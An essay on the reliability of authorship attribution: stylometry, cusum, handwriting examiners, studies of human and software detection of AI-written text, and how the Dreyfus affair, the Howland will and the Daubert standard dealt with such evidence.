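*A Funeral Elegy* is a 1612 poem by "W. S." In a 1989 book, the American scholar Donald Foster first explored the possibility that Shakespeare wrote it, according to *Attributing A Funeral Elegy*. The claim later reached the front page of the New York Times. Critics proposed other authors, but Foster continued for years to attribute the poem to Shakespeare.

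In June 2002, Foster conceded in *An elegy to the error* that the French scholar G. D. Monsarrat might have been right to attribute the *Funeral Elegy* to the dramatist John Ford. Kathman, who had long defended Foster's methods, agreed in *Don Foster and the Funeral Elegy, 2002* (2002) that Ford was more likely than Shakespeare to have written it.

Foster still maintained that the earlier rival attributions had failed because they were wrong. Even where he was right, ruling out a rival did not show that Shakespeare was the author. A poem can resemble Shakespeare's work far more than that of the other poets tested and still resemble Ford's even more. There was also little incentive to consider Ford. The Washington Examiner's *The Standard Reader* remarks that a new poem by Shakespeare is front-page news and a bad poem by Ford is not.

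In 2013 an anonymous tip on Twitter named J. K. Rowling as the author of *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel published under the name Robert Galbraith. The identification is often described as a triumph for stylometry, but the Sunday Times asked Juola and Peter Millican of Oxford University to compare the styles only after the tip. A reader's comment under Juola's account traces the leak to a partner at Rowling's law firm, who had told his wife's best friend.

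Juola divided the novel into eleven sections and compared them with one novel each by Rowling, Val McDermid, P. D. James and Ruth Rendell. He compared four features, and the results were mixed.

| Feature | Sections closest to Rowling | Sections closest to others |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths of words | 6 | James 5 |
| The 100 commonest words | 4 | McDermid 4, James and Rendell 3 between them |
| Groups of four characters | 3 | McDermid 8 |
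| Pairs of adjacent words | 9 | McDermid 2 |

Rowling was the only candidate who came first or second in every test. Juola wrote that she was probably the likeliest of the four, but that this did not prove she was the author. The newspaper asked her agent, and Rowling confirmed within a day that she had written the book.

Juola estimated that a random author would have a 1 in 2 chance of finishing in the top half on each test, and so a 1 in 16 chance of doing so on all four. He admitted that this treats the tests as independent, which they aren't, because they all measure the same words in different ways. But even if the figure is right, about 60 of every 1,000 novelists would pass by luck. If the real author always passes, someone who already thinks there is an even chance that Rowling wrote the book, because of the tip, should raise the odds that she did to 16 to 1. Someone who considers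 her just one of 1,000 possible novelists should still put the probability below 2%.

The analysis was useful for checking a name that somebody else had supplied. As Juola pointed out in *Scientific American*, a complete mismatch would have discredited the tip. His later article, *The Rowling Case*, proposed making this kind of check a standard procedure, in which analysts compare one previously named candidate with a set of other writers on several features. Researchers had by then proposed more than 1,000 sets of features, and Juola was concerned that anyone could run hundreds of analyses and publish the one that gave the desired answer.

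An AI-text detector can face a version of the missing-author problem even though "human" and "machine" cover every possibility. If its developers have collected little writing by people who learned English late, for example, such a person's essay may resemble the machine samples more than the human ones.

### Cusum in the courts

Cusum, short for cumulative sum, is a charting method from industrial quality control. Andrew Morton adapted it to decide whether more than one person had written a text. He held that each person has unconscious habits, such as how often they use two- or three-letter words or words that begin with a vowel, and that these stay the same in speech and writing.

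*Forensic Stylometry* (Holmes and Tweedie, 1995) describes the procedure. The analyst keeps a running total of how far each sentence is above or below the average length. If the average is 20 words and the sentences have 25, 18 and 17, the total goes 5, 3, 0. The analyst keeps a second running total of how far the number of habit words in each sentence is above or below its average. The analyst then plots both totals as lines, rescales one to lay it over the other, and looks for places where they separate. Another person's words are supposed to begin at those places.

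From 1990, defence lawyers used cusum to argue that police officers had altered their clients' confessions. It was vital to Tommy McCrossen's successful appeal in London in July 1991. It also featured in the trial of Frank Beck in Leicester that November and in two Irish cases, including Nicky Kelly's, which ended in a pardon. Holmes and Tweedie were concerned that the courts had accepted it so easily, when American judges at the time asked whether scientists generally accepted a technique.

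Independent tests gave very poor results. The psychologist David Canter analysed more than a hundred charts. He measured how closely the two lines agreed, rather than judging by eye, and treated a correlation below 0.9 as a sign of mixed authorship. This flagged 48% of the single-author texts and only 35% of the mixed ones. The likelihood ratio of a flag was therefore 35 ÷ 48, or about 0.7, so a flag was slight evidence that one person had written the whole text. The false-positive rate was lower, at 29%, for uncontested statements and personal accounts like those a court would see.

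Canter also had an assistant judge the charts by eye, as Morton recommended, without knowing where the texts came from. In every group, the assistant, who was sympathetic to Morton's claims, called 62% to 68% of the charts mixed, whether or not the texts were. A flag from that procedure has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it gives almost no evidence that a text is mixed.

Other researchers found reasons for the failure. For *A critical examination of assumptions underlying the cusum technique of forensic linguistics*, Sanford (also spelled Sandford), Aked and colleagues asked students to describe a short video in writing and aloud. Most of the supposedly fixed habits changed between the two, and the paper's abstract reports no support for Morton's claims. The result was especially damaging for work on confessions, which are often transcribed speech.

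The charts also have a mathematical defect. If sentence lengths vary independently, the variance of the running total after *i* of *n* sentences is *i*(1 − *i*/*n*) times the variance for one sentence. In a text of 100 sentences, it is about five times as large at sentence 50 as at sentence 5, so the line tends to stray furthest from zero in the middle, whoever wrote the text. Both lines must also return to zero at the end. When Holmes and Tweedie simulated a change of habit in a text of 25 sentences, the lines separated clearly if the change was in the first five sentences, but the change was almost invisible if it was in the last five.

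Morton and his supporters had mostly offered examples where the method worked. One was *Sanditon*, which Jane Austen left unfinished and another writer completed. Morton and a colleague reported a clear break where the second writer took over. Holmes and Tweedie applied the same criterion to 23 sentences by Austen alone, and it indicated a change of author there too. They also noticed that the scale of the original chart made the earlier gaps look smaller. An analyst who already knows where the author changes can easily see a break there in a chart like this.

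A version with a proper significance test did little better. On joined passages from four novels by Ian Fleming and Kingsley Amis, Hilton and Holmes got five of 18 results right by eye and eight with the improved test. On passages from the Federalist papers, the improved test was right in 14 of 30 cases. Canter and Chester (1997), in *Investigation into the claim of weighted Cusum in authorship attribution studies*, likewise found that weighted Cusum did not reliably distinguish text by one author from text by several. Farringdon (1996), in *Analysing for Authorship*, had presented the Cusum technique as an objective scientific method.

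Mosteller and Wallace counted small habits of wording, as Morton did, but unlike him they fixed the calculation in advance and measured how often their method was right on papers whose authors they knew. Forensic linguists still argue about what such testing should involve. *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* proposes validating a procedure for the kind of question a case raises, instead of certifying a general system. On that view, a detector's good score on news articles would not be a reason to trust it on a schoolchild's essay.

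### Writers who hide

Hamilton, Madison and Rowling concealed their names, but nothing suggests that they altered their style to mislead an analysis of word counts. Brennan and Greenstadt, in *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques*, tested what happens when people try to do so. Their participants had no special knowledge of linguistics or stylometry. The resulting collection contains work by twelve writers, recruited through classes, colleagues and friends. Each supplied about 6,500 words of existing formal writing as a sample, then wrote two new passages of about 500 words each. They described their neighbourhood while hiding their usual style, and their day in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy.

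The writers spent only about 30 to 40 minutes on this. Hiding their style reduced the attribution methods to random guessing, which would be right about 8% of the time with twelve candidates. Imitation succeeded in 68% to 91% of cases, depending on the method. Imitation is arguably more dangerous than hiding, because the investigator gets a definite answer that points to an innocent person.

In 2012 Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt developed this into a broader study, *Adversarial Stylometry*, which tested the same two manual strategies and an automated one. They called the effect on existing methods devastating, but its size is less certain than that word suggests. The writing samples used as exemplars were formal pieces, while the disguised passages described a neighbourhood, so some of the loss of accuracy may have come from the change of subject and genre. Measuring the effect of the disguise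 alone would require people to write the same descriptions in their normal style. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) repeated the work with a new collection of texts. It also notes that a disguise should ideally leave no conspicuous traces, which is harder than confusing the software.

Language models make it much easier to disguise a writing style. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, developed a way to rewrite students' forum posts so that researchers could share them without revealing who wrote them. One model reduces a post to bullet points that keep the content and drop the style, and another makes a template of its structure. A third then writes five new versions, each guided by posts from a different group of students who write similarly. Software adds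 a little random noise and picks the version closest in style to the average of the five.

On three collections of posts, the rewriting made it harder to link a post to its author, even for a model built for attribution, but the posts still sounded like student forum posts. A program can therefore remove much of what distinguishes one student's writing from another's while keeping what they share, although Li and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee of privacy.

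Similar work treats language models as the candidate authors. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, compare how probable a text is under each possible source, much as Mosteller and Wallace did with Hamilton and Madison. Their method identified the right source 74% of the time when both the subject area and the model version had changed since training, nine percentage points better than the best alternative. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) warns that a method can be highly accurate on unmodified text and still fail to identify the source after someone rewrites the text to mislead it.

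Rewriting can also cast suspicion on honest writers. If a student writes an essay and asks a model to reword it, the style may no longer match their earlier homework. A teacher who compares the two could easily take the mismatch as a sign that someone else wrote the essay.

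## Controlled tests of human examiners

Canter tested cusum on texts whose authors he knew and showed that it did not work. Document examiners had testified about handwriting for generations before anyone tested them this way on any scale. For *Exorcism of Ignorance as a Proxy for Rational Knowledge* (1989), the American law professors Risinger, Denbeaux and Saks searched for evidence that examiners could do what they claimed. They also asked the president of an examiners' society which books and journals her profession relied on. They found one experiment from 1939, one proficiency test from 1975 and four unpublished tests from 1984 to 1987.

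In a 1939 experiment, Fred Inbau of Northwestern University asked people to pick the genuine signature out of four. Three document examiners, only two of them practising, did slightly better than eight members of the public and seven bank employees, but the differences were not statistically significant. Inbau had trouble finding more examiners and thought that some did not want to risk their reputations.

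For the later tests, the Forensic Sciences Foundation sent the same documents to many crime laboratories.

| Year | Task | Laboratories that reported | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Match a letter to one of four suspects | 74 | 66 (89%) |
| 1984 | Attribute three threatening letters, one by a suspect imitating the writer of the other two | 23 of 41 | 0 |
| 1985 | Find the two signatures by the same person among twelve cheques | 32 of 42 | 13 (41%) |
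| 1986 | Match a note to one of three people, one of whom was imitating it | 31 of 48 | 4 (13%) |
| 1987 | Match an undisguised note to one of four suspects | 33 of 55 | 17 (52%) |

In 1984, 17 laboratories noticed that a different person had written the third letter, but none recognised him among the suspects. In 1986, 14 laboratories gave wrong answers, mostly by naming the imitator. After examiners complained, the foundation made the 1987 test easy. No laboratory named an innocent person that year, but 15 could not reach a conclusion.

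Risinger and colleagues averaged the results, treating the two parts of the 1984 test separately, and found that examiners were right 45% of the time, wrong 36% and undecided 19%. Leaving out the undecided reports raised the share of right answers to 57%. Pooling all the reports instead gave 61%, but that figure depends heavily on the 1975 test, which was probably the easiest. Of all the laboratories that requested the later tests, including those that never replied, only 18% returned a wholly correct report.

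These results are poor, but they are weak evidence about the profession. The foundation's own committee said the tests did not represent examiners' general performance, and nobody knows who in each laboratory took them. The tests also had no comparison group of laypeople. Risinger and colleagues considered this a major omission, because examiners are useful to jurors only if they can do something jurors can't. They pointed out that a comparison can reveal expertise only if the task is moderately difficult, since everyone succeeds when it is too easy and everyone fails when it is too hard.

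### Professionals against laypeople

Kam, Fielding and Conn compared professional examiners with laypeople in *Writer Identification by Professional Document Examiners* (1997). When two documents came from different writers, the professionals wrongly matched them 6.5% of the time and the laypeople 38.3% of the time. The laypeople also made many correct matches. Later researchers said they had "overmatched", so much of the professionals' advantage lay in knowing when a resemblance was not enough to declare a match.

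This was much better evidence of expertise than anything available in 1989. But examiners in Kam's tests compared each document with many others, so the percentages do not apply directly to a case with one note and one suspect.

### The 2022 study

The largest test so far is by Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, which the FBI Laboratory funded. They assigned 86 practising examiners 100 comparisons each over about ten months. Each comparison set had one questioned sample and up to five samples from a known writer. In 102 of the 180 different sets, the questioned and known samples came from different people.

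The researchers made those 102 sets difficult on purpose. Laypeople and a computer program looked for writers with similar handwriting, and examiners on the research team then threw out the easy pairs. Ten of the sets came from pairs of twins. Participants worked from digital images and chose one of five conclusions.

| Conclusion | Same writer (2,863 answers) | Different writers (3,713 answers) |
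|---|---|---|
| Written by the known writer | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably written | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably not written | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Not written | 1.1% | 29.6% |

The false-positive rate, for definite matches between different writers, was 3.1% (114 of 3,713), and the false-negative rate, for definite exclusions of the true writer, was 1.1%. A false match implicates an innocent person when police want to know who wrote a ransom note, and lets a forgery through when a family disputes a handwritten will.

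Examiners declared a definite match in 54.0% of same-writer comparisons and 3.1% of different-writer comparisons, a likelihood ratio of about 17. About 44% of the comparisons in the study were by the same writer, and 93% of definite matches were right. If only one suspect in ten had written the questioned document, about two-thirds of definite matches would be right.

The false-positive rate was 8.7% for twins and 2.5% for everyone else. For one pair of twins with very similar writing, 13 of 48 examiners wrongly declared a definite match and 19 more a probable one. Some examiners judged this pair twice, bringing the total to 23 definite matches. Examiners were often confident in these errors, rating the comparison easy or very easy in 19 of the 23.

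Eight examiners made 61 of the 114 false matches, and one of them wrongly matched 24% of the different-writer sets. Examiners with at least two years of formal, supervised training gave fewer definite answers than the rest, and 95% of their definite matches were right, compared with 90% for the others. Years of experience made no detectable difference, much as the foundation reported in 1987.

A second opinion would help, but less than one would expect from the overall error rate. When one examiner made a false match, another examiner looking at the same set made the same error 7.9% of the time, more than twice the general rate of 3.1%. This happened because errors were concentrated in the hardest sets. Examiners given the same set again months later chose exactly the same conclusion 68% of the time, though they almost never reversed a definite conclusion.

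### What to do with "no conclusion"

In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (2022), Kukucka objected that Hicklin and colleagues' false-match rate of 3.1% was too low because the denominator included inconclusive answers, which cannot be false matches. Removing those 547 answers leaves 3,166 and raises the rate to 3.6%. Kukucka also argued that a wrong answer of "probably written" should count as an error, because jurors respond to probable and definite matches in the same way.

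In *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues said that their appendix already gave the rates he proposed, and that he had miscalculated one of them as 8.2% instead of 9.3%. They denied that the research he cited showed jurors treating the two kinds of match alike. They also said that combining the categories hid a distinction examiners make deliberately.

The table shows how much each choice matters. The figure of 293 is the approximate number of wrong answers implied by the published percentages.

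| Errors counted | Answers counted | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite | All | 114 ÷ 3,713 | 3.1% |
| Definite | Without inconclusive | 114 ÷ 3,166 | 3.6% |
| Definite and probable | All | 293 ÷ 3,713 | 7.9% |
| Definite and probable | Without inconclusive | 293 ÷ 3,166 | 9.3% |

In this study, the numerator of the false-positive rate matters much more than the denominator, but only because most examiners usually gave an answer. Suppose an examiner compares 100 pairs by different writers, declines to answer 90 times, makes five false matches and gets five right. The false-positive rate is 5% if the inconclusive answers are included and 50% if they are excluded. Two participants in the study declined to answer more than half the time.

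Kukucka also calculated a rate of 9.1% for the examiners who finished every assigned set, saying that others had declined some comparisons. Hicklin and colleagues replied that participants could not choose which sets to do, and that the order of the sets kept even a half-finished batch representative. This seems to address the concern that examiners skipped hard sets, but weaker examiners may still have given up sooner.

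Both denominators are legitimate. Under the study's conditions, someone who did not write a note faces a 3.1% risk of a definite false match when their handwriting goes to an examiner. The 3.6% figure excludes comparisons that examiners called inconclusive. For a juror who has already heard a definite match, the likelihood ratio is more useful than either figure, and the choice of denominator barely changes it. Leaving the inconclusive answers out of both columns lowers it from about 18 to about 16. Counting probable matches as definite ones lowers it further, to about 11.

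GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts raise the same problem, especially if teachers go on to treat them as accusations.

### Knowing too much about the case

Hicklin and colleagues gave examiners only handwriting. In ordinary casework, an examiner may also hear that the suspect had a motive or has confessed. Larry Miller tested the effect of this information in *Bias Among Forensic Document Examiners* (1984), a small experiment with students trained in document examination. Students who received incriminating information were more likely to declare a false match with the suspect's handwriting.

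Kukucka and Kassin found a similar effect in *Do Confessions Taint Perceptions of Handwriting Evidence?* (2014). They asked laypeople to compare a bank robber's note with the handwriting of a defendant who had not written it. People who had read that the defendant had confessed and later retracted the confession saw more similarity and declared a match more often. Neither experiment tested experienced professionals, so the size of the effect on them is uncertain.

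Risinger and colleagues pointed out that sending a laboratory one suspect's handwriting implies that the police have other evidence against that person, even if the examiner hears no details. They suggested giving the examiner the suspect's writing along with similar samples from people who could not have written the document, much like an identity parade.

The bias also makes evidence look stronger than it is. If an examiner leans towards a match because of a confession, a jury that hears about both the confession and the match will count the confession twice. Similarly, a teacher who rereads an essay after a detector has flagged it may find the prose mechanical because of the flag, and then treat that impression as independent confirmation.

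### Readers of machine-made prose

Most people cannot recognise machine-made text. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that only two of 24 estimates for text were clearly above chance. This count is a little too pessimistic, because Ramos calculated the uncertainty from the number of readers. In one study, two admissions raters identified machine-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but two readers were too few for the result to count as clearly above chance.

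Some of the failures also come from weak test designs. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found in *Can Humans Tell?* that 1,054 participants could not tell human-written news from machine-made news, but about 98% of the items were machine-made. With so few human-written items, the test provides very little evidence about false positives.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, got a very different result by choosing readers with the right experience. They collected 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had language models write 150 more with the same titles and similar lengths. The readers judged all 300 articles in five batches of 60 and explained each decision.

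On the first batch, four people who did not use language models for writing flagged 57% of the machine-made articles and about 52% of the human ones, so their flags barely distinguished the two. Five people who often used the models for writing flagged 93% of the machine-made articles and 3.3% of the human ones, a likelihood ratio of about 28. The non-users felt nearly as confident as the frequent users. The researchers had noticed one of the frequent users in a pilot and then recruited four others with similar backgrounds. None of the five had any training in detection.

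Across all 300 articles, a majority vote of these five missed one machine-made article and flagged no human ones. With only 150 human articles, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2%. Individually, the five wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 12% of the human articles, with an average of 5.6%. If they had erred independently at that average rate, three or more would have wrongly flagged the same article only about once in 600 human articles. The vote worked well partly because they looked for different things. For example, one noticed stock names such as Emily and Sarah, while another focused on whether quotations sounded natural.

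The experts were less reliable individually. One caught 93% of the GPT-4o articles even after they were paraphrased, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer model whose contractions and slang seemed human to that reader. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in a batch that also contained text by Claude. A university that relied on a single experienced reader could easily have picked either of them.

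The models in that test are now old. Software has also caught up. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models with a simple prompt now match specialised detectors. Tests of human readers on text from newer models have had mixed results.

| Test | Readers | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 5 frequent users | News and magazine articles, wholly human or wholly machine-made | 299 of 300 right by majority vote |
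| *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* | 1 briefed student | Introductions to research papers | 108 of 120 right |
| Ferstler and colleagues | 15 avid readers | Human and machine translations of novels | 17 of 30 right |
| Joos and colleagues | 214 LinkedIn users | Human posts and the same posts after AI editing | 49% right |

*Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) first examined how models arrange the argument of an introduction. Models tend to include every standard step, such as naming a gap in earlier research, while human authors often leave one out. One student, who received a summary of these habits, correctly identified 54 of 60 introductions by Claude and wrongly flagged six of 60 human ones. The summary seems to have been based on the same collection as the test, which may have made the task easier than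 it would be with new papers.

In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) gave readers about 30 pages of each translation, so the readers' difficulty was not due to a lack of text. Frequent users of AI did no better than the others. Some readers took dashes as a sign of a machine or assumed that a machine would not swear. The plot, the characters and much of the structure of a translation come from the human novelist, so it probably contains fewer of the clues that Russell's experts used.

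Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, tested text that a person had written and a model had then revised. Readers were right 49% of the time if "don't know" counts as a wrong answer, and 56.5% if those answers are left out. Kukucka and Hicklin differed on the same scoring choice. Readers wrongly judged 48 of the 214 human posts they saw to be AI-altered (22%, or 25% without the "don't know" answers).

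Experience therefore seems to help most with text that a model composed from scratch. Training people to spot machine-made text has worked less well outside specialised material. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which training raised accuracy on GPT-3's output to only about 55%.

### Volunteers, stakes and live opponents

Hicklin's examiners were volunteers, and the worst examiners had little reason to join. Risinger and colleagues made the same point about laboratories that never ordered the foundation's tests. Russell's experts were paid freelancers chosen for their experience. Their results show what good readers can do, but a school would still have to find out whether its own teachers can do as well.

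Participants in most of these tests also knew that their answers were being checked and that a mistake would not send anyone to prison or end a student's degree, which could have made them more or less careful than usual. Hicklin's examiners lacked some of their normal safeguards because they could not ask for more samples or consult a colleague. The mix of items was also unusual. Half of Russell's articles were machine-made, and a reader who expects one essay in a hundred to be machine-made might flag far fewer texts, both machine-made and human-written.

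The biggest gap in this evidence concerns deception. Hicklin and colleagues included no signatures and told examiners that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had disguised their handwriting. Their 3.1% therefore measures how often examiners mistake two honest writers for one, not how often a forger such as Hofmann, who studied his targets' handwriting, would succeed. The 1984 and 1986 proficiency tests did include imitators, and examiners did very badly on both, although only 54 laboratories replied to the two combined.

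Russell and colleagues came closer to this with prose. They paid their experts to list the clues they used, compiled the answers into a guide and told o1-pro to write articles that would get past a reader who followed it. The experts' majority vote still caught all 30 articles, though one expert caught none. But the model wrote each article only once and got no feedback on which ones had failed.

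Outside controlled tests, people may not try hard to disguise machine-made text. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of paid survey respondents, reports that two raters were good at spotting machine-made answers, probably because the respondents were not trying to hide them.

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) tested whether warning writers about AI detection makes their work seem more human. Twenty-one people wrote opinion pieces with a chatbot, and Tabach warned about half of them that a detector would scan their work. Judges then compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one "written by a human". They picked the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. The effect is small, and the evidence is much weaker than 1,999 comparisons would usually provide, because only 21 people wrote the pieces and one or two unusually natural writers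 could produce the effect.

None of these writers could see a reader's verdict, revise the text and try again. A student can do this with a public detector but can hardly do it with a teacher.

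## Court records: when authentication evidence was admitted, limited or rejected

In 1989, American judges routinely admitted testimony from handwriting examiners, but according to Risinger and colleagues, no court had explicitly ruled on whether the examiners could do what they claimed. Judges have since considered the question and disagreed about the answer. Students accused of using AI have begun to sue, and judges in those cases have looked mainly at how the school or university handled the accusation.

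Experts gave courts impressive figures about disputed documents long before that. In two famous early cases, the figures were badly wrong, for different reasons.

### The Howland will

Sylvia Ann Howland, from a rich Massachusetts whaling family, died in 1865 and left about $2 million. Her will put roughly half in trust for her niece, Hetty Robinson. Robinson then produced an earlier will that left her everything, with an added page revoking all other wills. She had written that page herself, but it bore her aunt's signature, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Nathan Clifford, Robinson v. Mandell (1868)*. The executor conceded that the signature on the earlier will was genuine and argued that someone had traced it onto the added page.

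His witnesses included Benjamin Peirce, a Harvard mathematician. Under Peirce's direction, his son Charles compared the positions of the 30 downstrokes in every possible pair of 42 genuine signatures. There are 861 such pairs, so he made 25,830 comparisons of strokes. Reading the Markets' *The Witch of Wall Street and the Peirces* (2009) quotes the modern edition of Charles Peirce's writings, which reports that the strokes coincided 5,325 times, or about one time in five. In the disputed signature, all 30 coincided with those on the will. Benjamin Peirce treated the strokes as independent events and multiplied:

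**probability of 30 coincidences = (1/5)³⁰**

This comes to about one in 930 million million million. Peirce told the court the odds were one in 2,666 million million million, nearly three times too long. The exact rate of 5,325 in 25,830 would give one in 375 million million million. The discrepancy hardly matters, since any of these figures would rule out chance.

The assumption of independence matters much more. Someone who signs twice in a few minutes, with the same pen at the same desk, may produce two signatures that are alike throughout, so if the first ten strokes coincide, the eleventh probably will too. Peirce checked his formula against his son's counts, and it fits ordinary pairs fairly well. But it predicts about three pairs with 13 or more coincidences, and there were 20 among the 861 pairs, so it fails for the unusually similar signatures Peirce needed it for.

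A few very similar pairs of signatures would greatly change the probability. Suppose that in one pair out of 1,000, the signatures were so alike that each stroke had a 90% chance of coinciding. All 30 strokes would then coincide in about one pair in 24,000. These numbers are invented, and one in 24,000 would still be good evidence of tracing, but it would make a chance match far more plausible than Peirce's figure does.

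The court in *Robinson v. Mandell* rejected Robinson's claim without deciding whether the papers were genuine, though some popular accounts say it found the signature to be a forgery. Nathan Clifford, a Supreme Court justice sitting in a lower court, ruled that Robinson could not testify about her dealings with her aunt, because the law restricted such testimony when the other party had died. Her claim depended on an agreement between the two women to leave each other their property, and the remaining evidence did not prove one. The wills did not help, since the women had signed them at different times and Robinson's left her aunt nothing. Clifford wrote that the claim failed even "assuming all the papers to be genuine", so he did not have to give an opinion on Peirce's calculation.

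### The Dreyfus affair

In 1894 a French court-martial convicted Captain Alfred Dreyfus of passing military secrets to Germany. The case began when French intelligence obtained the *bordereau*, a handwritten list of documents, from a wastepaper basket in the German embassy. Handwriting experts disagreed about who had written it. Alphonse Bertillon, head of the Paris police's identification bureau, concluded that Dreyfus had written it to look like a forgery of his own handwriting. His theory therefore treated both similarities to Dreyfus's writing and differences from it as evidence against Dreyfus.

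Bertillon supported the theory with measurements. He looked at the beginnings and endings of 13 repeated long words, 26 places in all, and found four coincidences. He put the probability of a single coincidence at 0.2 and concluded that the probability of four was 0.2⁴, or 0.0016.

In 1904 France's highest court asked the mathematicians Darboux, Appel and Poincaré to examine Bertillon's system. In *Report of the Experts* (1904), they pointed out that his figure of 0.0016 is the probability of four coincidences in four attempts. Bertillon had made 26 attempts, and they put the probability of four coincidences in 26 at 0.7. The standard formula gives 0.79 for four or more, so their figure was roughly right and Bertillon's was several hundred times too small. The law professor D. H. Kaye, in *Revisiting Dreyfus* (2007), repeats the 0.7 but gives the number of attempts as 13, for which the probability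 would be only about 0.25.

The mathematicians also objected more broadly that Bertillon had searched the document for anything striking and then calculated how improbable it was. Any particular number is very unlikely to win a lottery, but a win by number 25 does not mean that anyone cheated, because some number had to win. Bertillon needed to calculate the probability of finding any coincidence that he would have counted in his favour. In a document with thousands of distances to measure, that probability is close to 1.

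They also explained why no calculation could give the probability that the document was forged. That depends on how probable forgery was before the coincidences were considered, which the court had to judge from the other evidence. At most, they wrote, a mathematician could say how much a coincidence multiplied the odds of forgery, a figure forensic scientists now call the likelihood ratio. Even this required knowing how often such coincidences would occur if the writer had used the system Bertillon imagined, and nobody knew that. Developers of machine-text detectors have a similar difficulty knowing how often a feature would appear in the essays of determined cheats.

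Bertillon took his measurements from a reconstructed copy of the *bordereau* that was typically off by half a millimetre, and in places by one or two. Darboux and colleagues found no scientific value in any of his analysis.

Kaye argues convincingly that bad mathematics did not convict Dreyfus, though writers on legal statistics often cite the case as proof that it can overwhelm a court. Most accounts attribute the first verdict to a senior intelligence officer's dramatic announcement that an "honorable person" had named Dreyfus as a traitor, and the army had also given the judges a secret dossier. At the second court-martial, in 1899, one expert amused the court by using Bertillon's method to conclude that a page of Bertillon's own report was a forgery, but the judges convicted Dreyfus again. The president pardoned him that year, and in 1906 the highest court annulled the verdict.

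Kaye concludes that courts can detect and correct such abuses. The Dreyfus case only partly supports this, because the refutations came in later proceedings, after the defence had had time to study the system and France's leading mathematicians had taken an interest. Few defendants can count on having that time or attracting that kind of expert interest.

### The American tests for expert evidence

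In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington refused to admit the results of an early lie detector based on blood pressure. It held that a scientific technique must have gained general acceptance in its field. New York and several other states still use versions of this test. The outcome depends heavily on how a judge defines the field, because the people who practise a technique nearly always accept it. Handwriting examiners accepted handwriting examination, for example, and so did courts that had heard their testimony for decades. The English courts that accepted cusum in the early 1990s did not apply even this test.

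In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced *Frye* in federal courts. Trial judges now had to decide for themselves whether scientific testimony was reliable. The Court suggested that they consider:

- whether anyone can test the technique, and whether anyone has
- whether researchers have published it and exposed it to peer review
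- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how practitioners use it
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

Judges weigh these factors, and a technique can pass without meeting all of them. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), which concerned an engineer's opinion about a burst tyre, the Court extended the judge's duty to every kind of expert, including those whose knowledge comes from experience. Experts could no longer avoid scrutiny by saying that their work was a skill rather than a science.

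Many trial judges still admitted doubtful expert opinions and left the jury to decide how much weight to give them. The judiciary's rules committee said this was often a mistake. An amendment to Rule 702 that took effect in December 2023 makes explicit that the party offering an expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, that it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The last condition matters for any test whose accuracy varies with the material.

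Rule 901, the authentication rule, requires much less, only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept the party's claim about a document. A witness who knows someone's handwriting can identify it without training, and jurors may compare the writing themselves.

Risinger and colleagues point out that even an expert who does better than chance can make a verdict worse if jurors would have done fairly well on their own and trust the expert too much.

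### Handwriting evidence after Daubert

The first important ruling came in *United States v. Starzecpyzel* (1995), a New York prosecution involving stolen art and allegedly forged signatures. Judge Lawrence McKenna concluded that handwriting comparison was not a science and would fail *Daubert*, but he admitted it because he decided that *Daubert* did not govern practical skills. *Kumho Tire*, which extended *Daubert* to such skills, came four years later. McKenna compared document examiners to harbour pilots, who learn a useful skill from experience without being scientists, and proposed to explain the difference between science and practical skill to the jury.

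The comparison with harbour pilots is too generous to examiners, because examiners learn much less from experience. A pilot who misjudges a channel runs the ship aground and knows it at once, while an examiner who gives a wrong opinion in court may never find out. In the 2022 study of examiners, years of experience made no detectable difference to accuracy.

After *Kumho Tire*, McKenna's distinction no longer exempted an expert from scrutiny. In *United States v. Hines* (1999), a bank robbery case in Massachusetts, Judge Nancy Gertner let an FBI examiner point out similarities and differences between the robber's note and the defendant's handwriting, but did not let her say that the defendant had written the note. Jurors could see the features for themselves and draw their own conclusion.

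Letting an examiner list similarities without giving a conclusion keeps an untested opinion out of the trial. But it leaves the hardest step, deciding whether the same person wrote both documents, to jurors, who are probably less able to do it than examiners. In Kam's 1997 test, laypeople wrongly matched documents by different writers about six times as often as professionals did. A jury that hears only the similarities might therefore be more likely than the examiner to see a false match.

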